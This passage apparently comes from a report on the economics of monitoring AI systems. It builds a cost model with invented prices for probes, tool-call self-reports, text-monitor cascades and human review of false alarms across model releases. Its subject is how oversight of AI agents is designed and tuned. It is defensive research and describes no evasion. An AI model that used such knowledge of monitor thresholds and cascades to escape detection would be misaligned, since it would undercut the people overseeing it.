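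A company can collect harmless cases cheaply for a probe that reads users' prompts, because it can run stored traffic through the new model. Harmless cases cost more for any monitor of an agent's conduct, because the new model has to do thousands of harmless tasks and someone has to confirm that it did them properly. If each run cost $1 (an illustrative price), ruling out a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would cost about $3,000 per release, and ruling out 0.01% would cost about $30,000.

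### A cost model for six releases

These costs fit into one formula:

total = shared setup + releases × (data + fitting + revalidation) + requests × (added compute + alarm rate × review cost).

The following prices are invented. In this example, serving a request costs one cent, and a person reviews each alarm for $2. Revalidation costs more for self-reports because it includes tests of the model.

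| Invented price | Probe | Tool-call report |
|---|---|---|
| Shared setup | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Data, per release | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Fitting, per release | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Revalidation, per release | $5,000 | $30,000 |
| Added compute, per request | $0.000001 | $0.00001 |
| Review, per alarm | $2 | $2 |

Over six releases, the probe costs $60,000 + 6 × $8,000 = $108,000 before it checks a single request. The tool-call report costs $60,000 + 6 × $42,000 = $312,000. Real alarms are rare enough to ignore, so the alarm rate is about the same as the false-positive rate. The totals are:

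| Requests over six releases | False-positive rate | Probe | Tool-call report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.01% | $108,000 | $312,000 |
| 1 million | 1% | $128,000 | $332,000 |
| 100 million | 0.01% | $128,000 | $333,000 |
| 100 million | 1% | $2.11 million | $2.31 million |
| 10 billion | 0.01% | $2.12 million | $2.41 million |
| 10 billion | 1% | $200.1 million | $200.4 million |

In the first three rows, the largest cost is setup for the probe and the six releases for the tool-call report. In the last three rows, reviewing false alarms costs more than everything else combined. At 10 billion requests and a 1% false-alarm rate, review costs $200 million, and the difference in price between the two methods is small by comparison.

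Added compute is never the largest cost of a probe or a tool call, so the probe's 10,000-fold compute advantage over a text monitor doesn't make it much cheaper than a tool call. The compute savings would matter if the alternative were a confession. If a confession adds $0.002 to each request, 10 billion requests cost $20 million in added compute, ten times the cost of reviewing alarms on 0.01% of requests.

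The two methods may have different false-positive rates. If the tool-call report's rate is 0.01% and the probe's is 1%, the report's extra $204,000 for releases pays for itself after about 10 million requests. If the probe's rate is 0.1%, this takes about 114 million requests. A company with heavy traffic should therefore care more about which monitor raises fewer false alarms than about which is easier to refit.

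In this model, the savings from reuse are also limited. If the company could keep its first probe through all five later releases, by repairing it without labels or by using anchors, it would save at most 5 × $3,000 = $15,000 in data and fitting, and it would still have to revalidate the probe each time. A self-report that kept working through five updates would save up to $60,000, but it would still need testing. Reusing a probe could save much more if the target required new expert labels for every model, or if the probe were trained on long texts.

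A cascade reduces the largest cost, which is human review. Suppose the probe sends 5.5% of 100 million requests to a text monitor that costs one cent per check, and 0.05% of all requests still raise an alarm afterwards, as in Anthropic's system. The text monitor costs $55,000, the reviews cost $100,000 and the probe costs $108,000, for a total of about $263,000. A probe that sends 1% of requests straight to a person costs $2.11 million, including the reviews. Building and updating the text monitor would add to the cascade's cost, but the company could spend a lot on that and still save money.

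The result depends heavily on the $2 for a review, which is the hardest price to find evidence for. Gao did not measure the cost of human review or of wrongly blocked actions, and the other studies of cheap monitors mostly report computing costs. If the system refuses flagged requests automatically, the company pays no reviewer, but some customers don't get an answer they should have had. The formula also leaves out the harm from missed misbehaviour, so it is a fair way to rank two monitors only if they catch about the same share of the same cases.
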